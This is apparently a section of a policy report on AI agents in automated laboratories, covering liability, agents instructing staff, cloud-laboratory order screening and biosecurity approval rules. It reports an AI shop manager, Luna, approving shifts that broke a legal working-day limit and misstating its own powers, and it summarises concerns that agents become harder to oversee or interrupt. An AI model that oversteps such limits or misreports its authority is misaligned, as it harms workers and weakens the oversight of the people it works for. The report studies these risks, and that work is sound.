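The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The technician could therefore claim against the agent's developer without proving negligence, but would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the developer doesn't comply, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

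The plant's owner could not use the directive to recover the cost of the reactor or the batch, because it does not cover property used only for professional purposes. The two companies would have to rely on their contract and on national law. If the ruined batch had injured patients, they could claim against the drug's manufacturer, because a medicine is also a product.

The developer is not always the right defendant. If a scientist entered the wrong temperature and the agent passed it on unchanged, the software may have had no defect, and the technician would probably need to show that somebody was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the developer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer, so a laboratory that rebuilds an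 agent to operate its reactors may take on more liability than it expects.

Two companies can agree on how to share the cost, but their contract cannot remove an injured person's rights under the directive. Their agreement should require each site to keep its own log of every instruction. If only the sending company has a record, the receiving site may be unable to show whether the fault lay in the command or in its own equipment.

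## May an agent give instructions to staff?

An agent with no access to a valve can still ask a technician to open it. The software checks in Toronto and at Duke University apply to commands sent to equipment, so they would not stop an instruction that a person reads and carries out.

Automated laboratories still depend on people to load samples, refill supplies and clear faults such as the jams that halt the A-Lab at night. A laboratory may have very few such staff. At the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, an automated system for studying microbes from cattle runs with one automation engineer and one microbiologist, according to Scientific American.

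### Requests, displayed steps and orders

Suppose a technician's screen shows the message "Replace the filter on pump 2". If this is a request, the technician can decline it or do it later. If it is the next step of an approved procedure, the authority comes from the people who approved the procedure, and the agent has chosen only when to show the step. If it is an order, it carries the employer's authority, and a technician who refuses may be disciplined or fired.

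An agent's instructions and requests to staff can have the same wording, so the software should label each message and name any procedure or supervisor behind it. Even a message labelled as a request can become an order in practice, because few technicians will feel free to refuse if the agent draws up the rota or reports on who did as it asked.

Some requests to staff are hardly controversial. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of how AI might help scientists with physical work, a cell biologist sketched a system that would notice an open incubator door in an empty equipment room and alert a scientist elsewhere in the building.

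### Guidance at the bench

LabOS, a system co-founded by Le Cong, displays protocol steps inside a scientist's glasses. The glasses also send video of the scientist's work to an AI model, which compares it with the protocol every five to ten seconds (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, *LabOS*, 2025). A warning appears if the scientist breaks sterile technique or leaves a reagent for the wrong time.

Cong and colleagues recorded more than 200 videos of laboratory work and had five experts mark the mistakes. Leading general-purpose models scored only about 2 out of 5 at finding them. A model that the team trained on laboratory video was more than 90 per cent accurate on recordings it had not seen. At a real bench, checks this far apart suit a long incubation better than pipetting, because someone can add the wrong liquid between checks.

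Cong told Scientific American that junior scientists with one week of LabOS training produced results he could not tell from an expert's (*AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*). He was judging his own system, and he gave no comparison with juniors taught by a person for the same week. Kourosh Darvish of the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium, who did not work on LabOS, called the direction promising but said the field needs common standards and validation.

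A Harvard University team tested a headset system called APEX in a cleanroom where researchers make microscopic devices (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*). Novices who had only the manual often failed to finish an etching procedure, while novices with APEX did as well as a typical experienced user. In a coating task, the novices with APEX produced a film of the right thickness at the first attempt, and the others could not complete the procedure. However, comparing APEX with a manual is a weak test, because most newcomers to a cleanroom learn from a colleague.

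APEX also caught the kinds of mistakes that experienced people make. When a user entered 100 watts for 10 seconds, the headset warned that the procedure required 50 watts for 30 seconds. APEX's average accuracy across four types of etching error was 96 per cent.

That figure would still mean many false alarms in routine work, where most steps are correct. Suppose staff carry out 1,000 steps and get 10 wrong, and the system is equally accurate on right and wrong steps. It would catch nine or ten of the mistakes but also flag about 40 correct steps, so roughly four in five warnings would be wrong. A novice who followed every warning would introduce new errors.

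### When the agent departs from the procedure

APEX can revise a procedure as well as display it. When the Harvard team was making soft brain probes, a thin film was hard to move onto the device, and APEX immediately switched to a different transfer method. This ability is one of the system's main attractions in a research cleanroom, but an operator in a drug plant who followed such a revised instruction would depart from the approved procedure.

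Section 211.100(b) of the US drug manufacturing rules requires any deviation from written procedures to be recorded and justified, whether the instruction came from an agent, a supervisor or the owner of the company.

In a hypothetical example, the approved procedure lets an operator dry a batch of granules for 40 to 60 minutes. An agent sees that the granules are still damp and tells the operator to continue to 55 minutes, which is within the procedure. If the agent says 70 minutes, the operator should stop and call a supervisor, even if the agent is right about the moisture. If the granules have already dried for 70 minutes, the batch record must show it, and the quality unit must assess how the extra heat affected the product.

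The record should include the agent's message because it explains why the deviation happened, but the message does not justify the deviation. Purolea's owner had relied on an agent to mention any legal requirement, and was no less responsible for a requirement the agent left out.

Section 211.25 limits who may receive the instruction. Everyone who makes a medicine needs the education, training and experience to do their assigned tasks. Qualified people must train them in the particular operations they perform. A novice does not meet this standard just by completing an unfamiliar task with a headset's guidance. Before an agent assigns a job, software should check the worker's training record and block the assignment if the training is missing or out of date.

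Guided practice could be part of that training, as long as a qualified person confirms afterwards that the operator can do the task. The operator should also show that they can do the task, or stop it safely, with the headset off.

Agents can also help write the procedures. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* describes one that watches a researcher explain and perform a task, then drafts a protocol. Human raters gave its drafts for ten procedures an average of 4.1 out of 5. In a drug plant, such a draft has no authority over an operator until the quality unit approves it.

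### An AI manager with human staff

The people who received advice through the headsets had human managers. The company Andon Labs has gone further by putting agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. From April 2026, the agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants, set pay, drew up rotas and handled leave requests. Luna, the agent managing the shop, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

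In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported Luna's first dismissal of a worker. The agent had less independence than the headline suggests. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

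Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The agents were also lenient about leave. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026) recounts that they approved all 26 requests, including one that closed the shop for a day because nobody could cover the shift. The accounts conflict on discipline. The Next Web describes a series of warnings to the worker, while Huxiu found no formal warning from Luna after 27 late arrivals by its staff.

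In another act of generosity, Luna agreed when a worker who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May. Huxiu reports that this broke a local limit on consecutive working days, and people had to step in. This was the most worrying decision for a laboratory or factory, because in a chemical plant it could leave an exhausted operator in charge of a reactor.

Luna's account of its powers was unreliable. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post about the shop, Luna wrote that it had changed employees' schedules without prior human approval and could "technically" fire them. But Andon Labs is the legal employer, and the company made the final decision on the dismissal. Fortune (2026) describes the employment terms as guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Staff who want to know what an agent may order them to do need a written answer from their employer.

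Staff also need to know what they may do without the agent. In June, two visitors could not buy anything because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee to take payment. A technician should never have to wait for an agent to come back online before turning off a heater.

This was one small retail trial, run by a company that looks for such failures, so it cannot show how often AI managers make mistakes. It does show that people can remain the legal employer while an agent makes most of the daily decisions, and that they may notice a bad decision only by chance.

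### Safety duties and the right to refuse

An employer cannot pass its safety duties to an agent. Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, an employer must keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Laboratories that use hazardous chemicals also need a written chemical hygiene plan, which must identify the operations that require prior approval from the employer or someone the employer designates. A laboratory that uses agents should name a person to give this approval, so that nobody mistakes an agent's message for it.

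US workers have a limited right to refuse a dangerous task. Federal regulation 29 CFR 1977.12 protects a worker who refuses in good faith when all of these conditions hold:

- A reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury.
- There is no reasonable alternative and too little time to have the danger removed through the usual official channels.
- The worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, where possible, and the employer has not done so.

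The third condition is hard to apply when the worker's daily contact is an agent. The regulation dates from the 1970s and does not address whether typing an objection to the agent counts as asking the employer. A company can resolve this by giving staff a human contact on every shift and treating any objection sent to the agent as notice to the company.

In the EU, the 1989 framework directive on safety at work protects workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Except in rare, justified cases, the employer must not ask them to return while a serious and imminent danger remains. If guidance software kept displaying the next step after a worker had walked away from a leak, the employer could be in breach. When a worker stops work because of danger, the software should therefore stop giving instructions until a person allows it to resume.

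Both protections apply only to serious danger. They do not cover a technician who merely suspects that an instruction will ruin a batch or damage an instrument, so the employer has to write its own rules giving staff a wider right to question instructions and stop work.

### Task allocation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes some workplace systems as high-risk, which brings extra duties for developers and employers. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists task allocation among the uses covered, along with monitoring workers, evaluating performance and deciding on promotion or dismissal. Not every AI system used in employment is high-risk (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

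Annex III of the Act covers task allocation when the system assigns work based on a person's behaviour, traits or characteristics. That would probably include an agent that gives the most delicate weighing to the technician with the fewest past errors, but not one that gives the next job to whoever is free. Smart glasses could also be covered if the employer used the mistakes they recorded to evaluate the wearer.

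An employer that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people with the authority to oversee it, tell workers and their representatives before using it on them, and keep its logs for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The safety directive and ordinary employment law already apply.

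### Better instructions, fewer questions

Many errors at the bench come from lapses that a timely reminder could prevent. Scientists in *Beyond the Desk* often complained of forgetting a detail of a procedure or losing concentration during hands-on work. An agent can remind every operator at the right moment, at any hour. A strict rule against agents instructing staff would prevent these reminders.

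People may stop questioning the instructions they read. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) described a presumption that a managing AI was correct, which made it hard to depart from its instructions. They also had fewer chances to ask a colleague or negotiate an exception. Automation bias would add to the effect. Cong told GEN that AI will flatten laboratory hierarchies and blur the line between senior and junior scientists. He welcomes this change, but it might also add to the effect, because a novice who doubts an instruction would have fewer experienced people to ask.

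*The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes another study, in which workers resisted software that had authority over them. That software evaluated people's work, so the study does not rule out that staff would obey step-by-step guidance. Resentment would create a different danger if staff quietly worked around the agent's instructions and left the record showing that they had followed them.

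An agent may also know too little about the person it is instructing. Cameras can help it check protective equipment. *Enhancing safety with an AI-empowered assessment and monitoring system for BSL-3 facilities* reports that an AI system in a high-containment laboratory in Taiwan recognised protective suits with about 97 per cent precision and recall. The system would still miss about three suits in 100, and a camera that can recognise a suit may not detect a torn glove. Fatigue is harder to detect, but software can at least enforce a limit on hours, which would have blocked the month of shifts that Luna approved.

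Dividing a task can hide its purpose or danger from everyone who works on it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a law paper, warns that when agents give jobs to hired people, responsibility can become so spread out that nobody is clearly responsible. Dividing a task can also cause an accident without any criminal intent. If an agent asks one technician to switch off a room's extractor fan for maintenance and another to open a drum of solvent there, each request looks ordinary on its own. The agent should tell both technicians what the whole job is, and one named supervisor should be able to see every open instruction.

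Supervisors cannot read every message on a busy shift, so the most useful limit is on what the agent may send. In a drug plant, the agent should send only steps from approved procedures, with values within approved ranges. A research laboratory needs more room to improvise, so it could let the agent write new requests but have them go to a supervisor first if they involve an unfamiliar chemical, a change to safety equipment or a task for which the worker has no training.

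Workers must be able to query an instruction or stop work without being penalized. If the agent that gives the instructions also scores productivity, each question will count against the person who asks it. The employer should keep instruction and scoring separate and have a person review refusals, partly because a cluster of them may point to a bad procedure.

An agent should need no approval to warn staff to stop work or leave a room, because a delay could kill someone and a false alarm wastes only some time and perhaps a batch. A person should decide when it is safe to go back in.

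## What do cloud laboratories check before they run an order?

When an agent orders work from a cloud laboratory, the staff who load the samples work for another company and may never have met the customer. They depend on the checks their employer makes before the robots start. Two US providers, Ginkgo Bioworks and Emerald Cloud Lab, explain in some detail how they price and run orders, but publish much less about how they decide whether to accept one.

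### An order at Ginkgo

Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) launched Ginkgo Cloud Lab in March, giving customers remote access to more than 70 instruments. Customers can choose a fixed service from a catalogue, mostly for making and measuring proteins, or describe an experiment in ordinary language to an AI agent called EstiMate. EstiMate assesses whether the equipment can run the experiment and gives a price.

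Ginkgo Cloud Lab publishes ordering instructions for AI agents. The agent requests the list of services, submits an order and receives a link to a payment page. According to the lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents*, a typical order includes the customer's email address, the chosen service and the protein sequences.

The instructions don't describe any check on who the customer is or what the requested protein does. Ginkgo may make such checks before it runs anything, and separate terms of service apply. The instructions also don't explain when staff look at an order or what would lead them to refuse it. Ginkgo directs customers with very long sequences to contact the company, but this looks like a technical limit.

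The software company Kortix offers AI agents a guide to ordering from Ginkgo through its website. Customers who order this way agree to the terms before they receive a feasibility report and a quote. If the agent accepts the terms, the person paying may never have read them.

Ginkgo lists purified protein among the deliverables of several services, although LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* describes the service as "data in, data out". A provider that ships material needs to know who will receive it and where, as well as who paid.

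### An order at Emerald

Emerald's customers open an account, ship their samples and design experiments in a program called the Command Center. Emerald's staff then carry out the work on automated equipment while the customer follows it online, according to Lab Manager's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time*. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Traditional Labs Present Barriers to Experimentation* advertises that experiments begin within 24 hours of submission, and after 12 hours on average, so any human review has to fit into that time.

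Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) gives the company the power to refuse work at almost every stage.

| Stage | What the customer must do | What Emerald may do |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Register with a valid email address and protect the log-in | Suspend the account or, for serious breaches, ban the customer |
| Protocol | Make sure the experiment is lawful and safe | Inspect the experiment and refuse it for any reason |
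| Price | Pay the subscription and the cost of materials | Refuse a payment, which cancels the transaction |
| Materials | Disclose truthfully what the samples are | Refuse an unfamiliar hazardous substance until it has certified the description; destroy or return dangerous samples |
| Execution | Keep to the agreement | Cancel a waiting experiment; after a suspension, decide whether a running one finishes |
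| Data | Download the results | Inspect them for safety problems and errors |

The laboratory works at biosafety level 2, a US standard for handling microbes of moderate hazard, and accepts no work that needs stricter containment. Its terms also exclude clinical research and diagnosis.

Emerald doesn't promise to use these rights on every order. The terms don't state whether a person reads each protocol, how the company confirms a customer's identity or how often it refuses work. *Safe-SDL* reports that Emerald authenticates users, encrypts communications and validates commands against authorised experiment definitions. This validation can show that a command belongs to a permitted type of experiment, but not why the customer wants the result.

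The terms also restrict agents by allowing only "a human being" to use the laboratory, through Emerald's interface or the programming tools it provides. Read literally, this excludes an agent that submits its own orders, but it leaves open whether a scientist may submit a protocol that an agent wrote. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under the account, "with or without your knowledge or consent". A scientist who lets an agent use the log-in is therefore responsible for all the agent's orders, including any they have not seen.

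### How many cloud laboratories are there?

In March 2026, the three main cloud laboratory companies that outside biologists could hire were Ginkgo, Emerald and Strateos. Strateos was shifting towards installing software at clients' own sites, so a count of three may overstate how much hosted work was available. Discussions of biological risk sometimes assume that dozens of cloud laboratories are in business, or even a hundred.

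Higher counts of cloud laboratories usually use a broader definition. RAND, a US research organisation, identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide in 2025, but most appear to be internal platforms that a start-up or university scientist could not hire. Others offer a narrow range of tests. Carnegie Mellon University's cloud laboratory is an additional facility but not an independent design, because it is based on Emerald's platform.

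Using a cloud laboratory has also taken considerable money and work. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. To run an unusual protocol, a customer has to write it in the provider's software, confirm that the instruments can do it and usually work through the problems with the provider's engineers. The engineers will ask what the experiment is for, which serves as an informal check on the customer.

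A catalogue that agents can order from removes much of that conversation, but it also provides some protection by limiting customers to services the provider has designed. Custom protocols need the conversation most, because the customer has more freedom and the provider knows less about the likely result.

### What GPT-5 did in Ginkgo's laboratory

The OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment mentioned earlier shows what an automated check can do when the customer is already a trusted partner. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes how OpenAI's model GPT-5 searched for cheaper ways to do cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins in a mixture of material extracted from cells instead of in living cells. The test product was a fluorescent protein commonly used as a benchmark.

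GPT-5 chose the ingredients of each mixture and their amounts, interpreted the results and planned the next round. The experiments used plates with 384 small wells, and most plates held four copies each of 78 mixtures. Software checked every design before the robots ran it. The checks included the plate layout, the controls, the number of copies, whether the volumes were permitted and whether the ingredients were available. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed these checks.

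Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that the robots followed, because the team had decided not to let GPT-5 write them. When GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture gave very different results, staff tested and adjusted the stock solutions. They also bought some of the new ingredients GPT-5 suggested and improved the cell extract and the DNA.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed. These held a reported 29,527 different mixtures, although the figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. The project's total of 36,000 also includes about 100 other plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier report, and gave 27 per cent more protein per litre.

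It is unclear how much GPT-5 contributed to this. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after the team had given the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that reported the earlier record. The better extract and DNA were introduced at the same time. The $698 figure came from another group's published results, so the two mixtures were not compared side by side in one laboratory. When Smith and colleagues used one of the new mixtures to make 12 other proteins, a standard test showed six of them clearly and another test detected nine.

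The team found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 changed a volume that was supposed to stay fixed, so the wells received too much liquid. In the other, it converted units incorrectly, so each well received only two ingredients and made no protein. The software had passed both designs. The team tightened the check after the first error, but the low error rate includes only the flaws that somebody noticed afterwards.

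OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that the validation was meant to ensure that the robots could physically carry out the designs. The results support letting an agent choose mixtures within a protocol that people have written, but they offer no evidence that the same software could screen orders from strangers, because a harmful experiment can also be physically feasible.

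### Who is the customer when an agent places the order?

A cloud laboratory may confirm that an account belongs to a university chemist, who then gives an agent a goal and a budget and lets it write the orders. The agent may change direction after each result, so by the tenth order the work may differ greatly from what the chemist described when opening the account. The laboratory has vetted the chemist, but the chemist did not write the order and may not have read it.

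If laboratory staff email to ask what an experiment is for, the agent might answer, but they need to hear from someone who can take responsibility for the work. The identity standards discussed earlier could show that an agent acts for a chemist without showing that the chemist understands the order.

A single order may also not reveal a project's purpose when an agent divides the work among laboratories, as can happen when tasks are divided among staff. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes a hypothetical agent that prepares samples in one laboratory, measures them in a second and sends them to a third for detailed imaging.

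### Should laboratories screen people or protocols?

One approach is to check the customer, as Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose in *Know Your Scientist*. Their three-tier system for AI protein-design tools is inspired by banks' rules against money laundering. They argue that content filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do. Their proposal concerns design software, but a cloud laboratory that receives such a protein faces the same uncertainty.

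*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) relies more on screening the order itself. When an agent requests a biological sequence, an independent AI system would examine it with structure-prediction models, and complex protocols in sensitive areas would go to a human committee. The proposal does not rely on central software screening alone.

Checking customers has limits too. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta doubt how well a provider could verify a customer's address or university affiliation (*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, 2025, an analysis linked to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI). They expect such checks to hinder a small group more than a government, which can order through a real research institute.

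Cloud laboratories therefore need both kinds of check. Every account should have a named person who is responsible for its orders and can explain them. That person should declare whether an agent will compose or submit the work, and describe the project and the limits on the agent. If a later order falls outside that description, staff can contact the named person through a channel the agent does not control.

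Staff should also be able to review the whole protocol. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a prototype that converts protocols from several formats into a common map of the workflow and applies configurable rules. It covers hazards such as shipping and waste as well as biosecurity, and it helps people decide which orders to examine. Gault built it at a hackathon, so it is a demonstration, not a proven filter. It would also miss any part of the project that the customer had sent elsewhere.

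Providers would need to cooperate to check work that a customer divides among them. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a proposal for a cloud-laboratory security consortium, modelled on the self-regulation of companies that make DNA to order. A common standard should be easier to agree on now, while there are few providers, than after the industry has grown. The standard could require each laboratory to keep the protocol, the responsible person's approval and a record of any refusal in a format the others could read. A customer could then use the same project description with every provider, although a dishonest customer could still submit different descriptions.

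### The cost of careful screening

Brockmann and colleagues note that compliance takes considerable resources and that start-ups often have few to spare. Checks take up a much larger share of the price on small orders. Four samples at Ginkgo's lowest price cost $156. If a biologist spends half an hour reviewing the order at $100 an hour (an invented rate), the review costs $50, nearly a third of the price. A $500 identity check on a customer with a $250,000 contract costs 0.2 per cent of the contract's value. Full review of every small order could therefore make the cheapest services unprofitable.

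If software sent only 2 per cent of orders to that biologist, the average cost would fall to $1 an order. But if one order in 10,000 were dangerous, the biologist would see about 200 harmless orders for each dangerous one, even if the software flagged every dangerous order. The biologist could start to ignore alarms that are nearly always false, as hospital staff can with drug alerts. Brockmann and colleagues say that providers have few warning signs to look for beyond listed chemicals, microbes and toxins, so reducing the false alarms will be difficult.

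Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a protocol may reveal which disease a drug company is working on or which molecule it prefers. Emerald Cloud Lab keeps customers' content private by default but reserves the right to inspect it for safety. A customer may accept inspection by one provider but object if competitors' suppliers can read the same file.

Providers could limit what they exchange to the responsible customer's identity, the general type of concern and the outcome of the review. Even this could harm an honest scientist if one laboratory's false alarm led all the others to refuse their work. The provider should tell the customer about the refusal and give them a way to challenge it before sharing the record, unless a warning could help someone conceal a serious threat.

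### Export controls on remote experiments

A remote order may also need a government's permission. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or information abroad. The Australia Group, an informal body whose 43 participants include the EU and all its member states, coordinates controls on items that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. Brockmann and colleagues examined how the EU's version of these controls applies to the steps of a cloud-laboratory order.

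| What crosses the border | When a licence may be necessary |
|---|---|
| Samples sent to the laboratory, or products sent back | The item is on a control list, or the exporter knows or has learned from the authorities that it may be for a weapons programme |
| Instructions, interim results and final data | They contain controlled technical information, and no exemption applies |
| Online access to the provider's software | The software is controlled, and the country treats access as an export |
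| Advice from the provider's staff | The advice counts as controlled technical assistance |

Physical shipments are the easiest to check. If a laboratory abroad makes a protein and posts it to the customer, the provider can compare the parcel's contents with a control list. If the customer sends only a sequence and receives only measurements, customs officials have nothing to inspect. The data may still be controlled, but much of it comes from early research and could qualify for the basic science exemption.

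The law applies less clearly to the service itself. Most cloud laboratories let customers use their software through a website without sending them a copy, and countries disagree about whether this is an export. Running an automated experiment does not clearly meet the definition of technical assistance either. The case for requiring a licence is stronger if staff help design the experiment. The definitions do not clearly cover the same help from an AI assistant.

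Emerald's terms require both parties to obey export law but make the customer solely responsible for how it uses the laboratory, including where it transfers data and samples. The terms give California as the physical laboratory's location but also apply Texas rules on controlled substances. A customer should confirm where the work will take place, because the location affects which authorities may require a licence. The SIPRI analysis dates from May 2025, so both parties also need to check the current rules in their own countries.

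An agent could make violations harder to prosecute. In many countries, prosecutors must show that an exporter intended to break the rules. Brockmann and colleagues expect this to be difficult when a person stops being involved soon after writing the initial instructions. A person who gives an agent only a broad goal is involved even less. The laboratory's records would show what happened. To establish what the customer knew, investigators would also need the original request to the agent, the customer's declared purpose and any warnings the customer received before approving the order.

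## Which biological work calls for a person's approval?

A cloud laboratory can refuse almost any order, but some biological experiments need approval from a committee or a government wherever they take place. Most of the rules requiring this approval are older than AI agents. Automation has revived the question of whether they cover the right work, because it raises two concerns that call for different remedies.

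### Misuse and unintended harm

One concern is deliberate misuse. Keeping cells alive or handling a virus takes practice and is hard to learn from written instructions. This has limited what a person with bad intentions and no training could do. If an agent could plan the work and robots could carry it out, that person might need much less skill.

The other concern is harm that nobody intends. Some of it comes from ordinary accidents, such as a spill or a mislabelled tube. An agent may also reach its goal in a harmful way. If an honest researcher tells an agent to maximise the amount of protein that a culture makes, the agent has no reason to choose a harmless version of the protein unless somebody makes safety part of the goal.

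The US government defines biosafety as reducing the risk of unintentional exposure or release, and biosecurity as preventing theft, misuse and intentional release. An identity check may stop a malicious customer, but it won't prevent an accident caused by an honest scientist's agent. Sealed cabinets protect staff from spills, whatever the cause, without helping a lab judge a customer's intentions.

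The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, also treats misuse separately from loss of control in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026). The brief says agents could make misuse worse by lowering the barriers to entry, so that more people can use existing methods, or by raising the ceiling of harm, so that experts can do things they could not do before. Access to cloud laboratories could lower the barriers further. On loss of control, the brief warns that people may find harmful activity harder to detect or interrupt as agents do more of the work themselves.

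The brief draws on conversations with experts and other groups' studies, and it describes its conclusions as preliminary. It is better evidence of what developers worry about than of how likely those things are to happen.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the barrier of hands-on skill. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, including accurate pipetting and keeping cells alive. Together, the tasks modelled the skills involved in making a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One could search the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

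Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the internet group to succeed. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. About 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect from those models is therefore unlikely, but the trial cannot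 rule out a moderate benefit or none.

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Headsets such as APEX, which respond to what the wearer is doing, might therefore help novices more than a chat window does.

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, helped pay for the trial. Both advised on its design but had no authority over it.

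Studies of work done on a computer have found larger effects. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) cites one in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. In a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists working within their own specialties. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026, in which agents could already choose and operate several kinds of biological software at a basic level.

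### Why the trial does not settle what an agent with robots could do

The trial measured what people could do by hand, but an agent that controlled robots might not need a person to do that work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the effect of models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. The models in the trial also date from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

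But the trial could also make misuse look easier than it is. The participants did not have to obtain equipment or materials, because their laboratory was already fully equipped and stocked. Using robots also brings its own obstacles. Ginkgo's laboratory depended on its staff even when GPT-5 designed the experiments, and a malicious customer would have to get past such staff or do without them.

The trial provides no evidence about unintended harm, because every participant was working towards a goal that the researchers had chosen. To study that risk, researchers could instead give an agent a harmless goal in a simulated laboratory, forbid some methods of reaching it on safety grounds, and count how often the agent used a forbidden method or asked a person first.

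Governments therefore have to decide without a good estimate of the probability, but they can judge how bad the worst outcome would be. An experiment that could start an epidemic should require a person's approval in advance, even if the chance is small and unknown. The same argument would be absurd for most of the work in a biology department.

### Which work already needs approval

US rules already single out the most dangerous experiments, mainly through the conditions attached to federal money.

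| Work | Who must approve it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many experiments with recombinant or synthetic DNA | The institution's biosafety committee | In force where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research; NIH has proposed a broader policy |
| Research that might make a biological agent more dangerous | The institution's review panel, an independent federal body and the funding agency | New policy, being phased in |
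| Research that would make an agent more dangerous, with serious consequences for society | Nobody, because federal funding is banned | Same policy |
| Possession of listed dangerous agents and toxins | The Federal Select Agent Program | In force |

The middle two rows come from the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research, whose results could do serious harm as well as good. The new policy relies less on lists of microbes and more on what an experiment could produce. It bans "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes making a microbe more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat.

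The scientist who leads a project must state in writing whether it might fall into this category. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at the institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. If the project is being considered for funding, the independent federal body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels.

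Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology. Purely computational research remains allowed, even when it involves designing new biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make an agent designed this way. In an automated laboratory, a single command could start that physical work, so the natural point to require a person's approval is before the command runs.

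The policy does not mention automated laboratories, but it covers companies as well as universities if they receive federal money for life sciences research. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours, which will be difficult with an agent in charge of the equipment. A scientist who left an agent to work alone for hours, as in Toronto, would need software that paused the work when a plan or result came close to meeting the definition of such research. An institution that fails to recognise and report this research can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

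The select agent rules still apply alongside the new policy. A laboratory must register before it holds a listed pathogen or toxin, and the government must approve each person with access after a security check. An AI agent cannot pass that check, so an approved person would have to remain responsible for anything it did with the material.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would extend biosafety committees' oversight from recombinant and synthetic DNA to all biohazards, while removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October. In the EU and the UK, laws on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms require the authorities' consent before work in the higher-risk classes begins.

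### DNA synthesis screening in the US, UK and EU

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Screening an order means comparing its sequence with those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checking who the customer is. The comparison works the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the sequence.

The United States began with voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework then made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left the rules uncertain for a year and a half.

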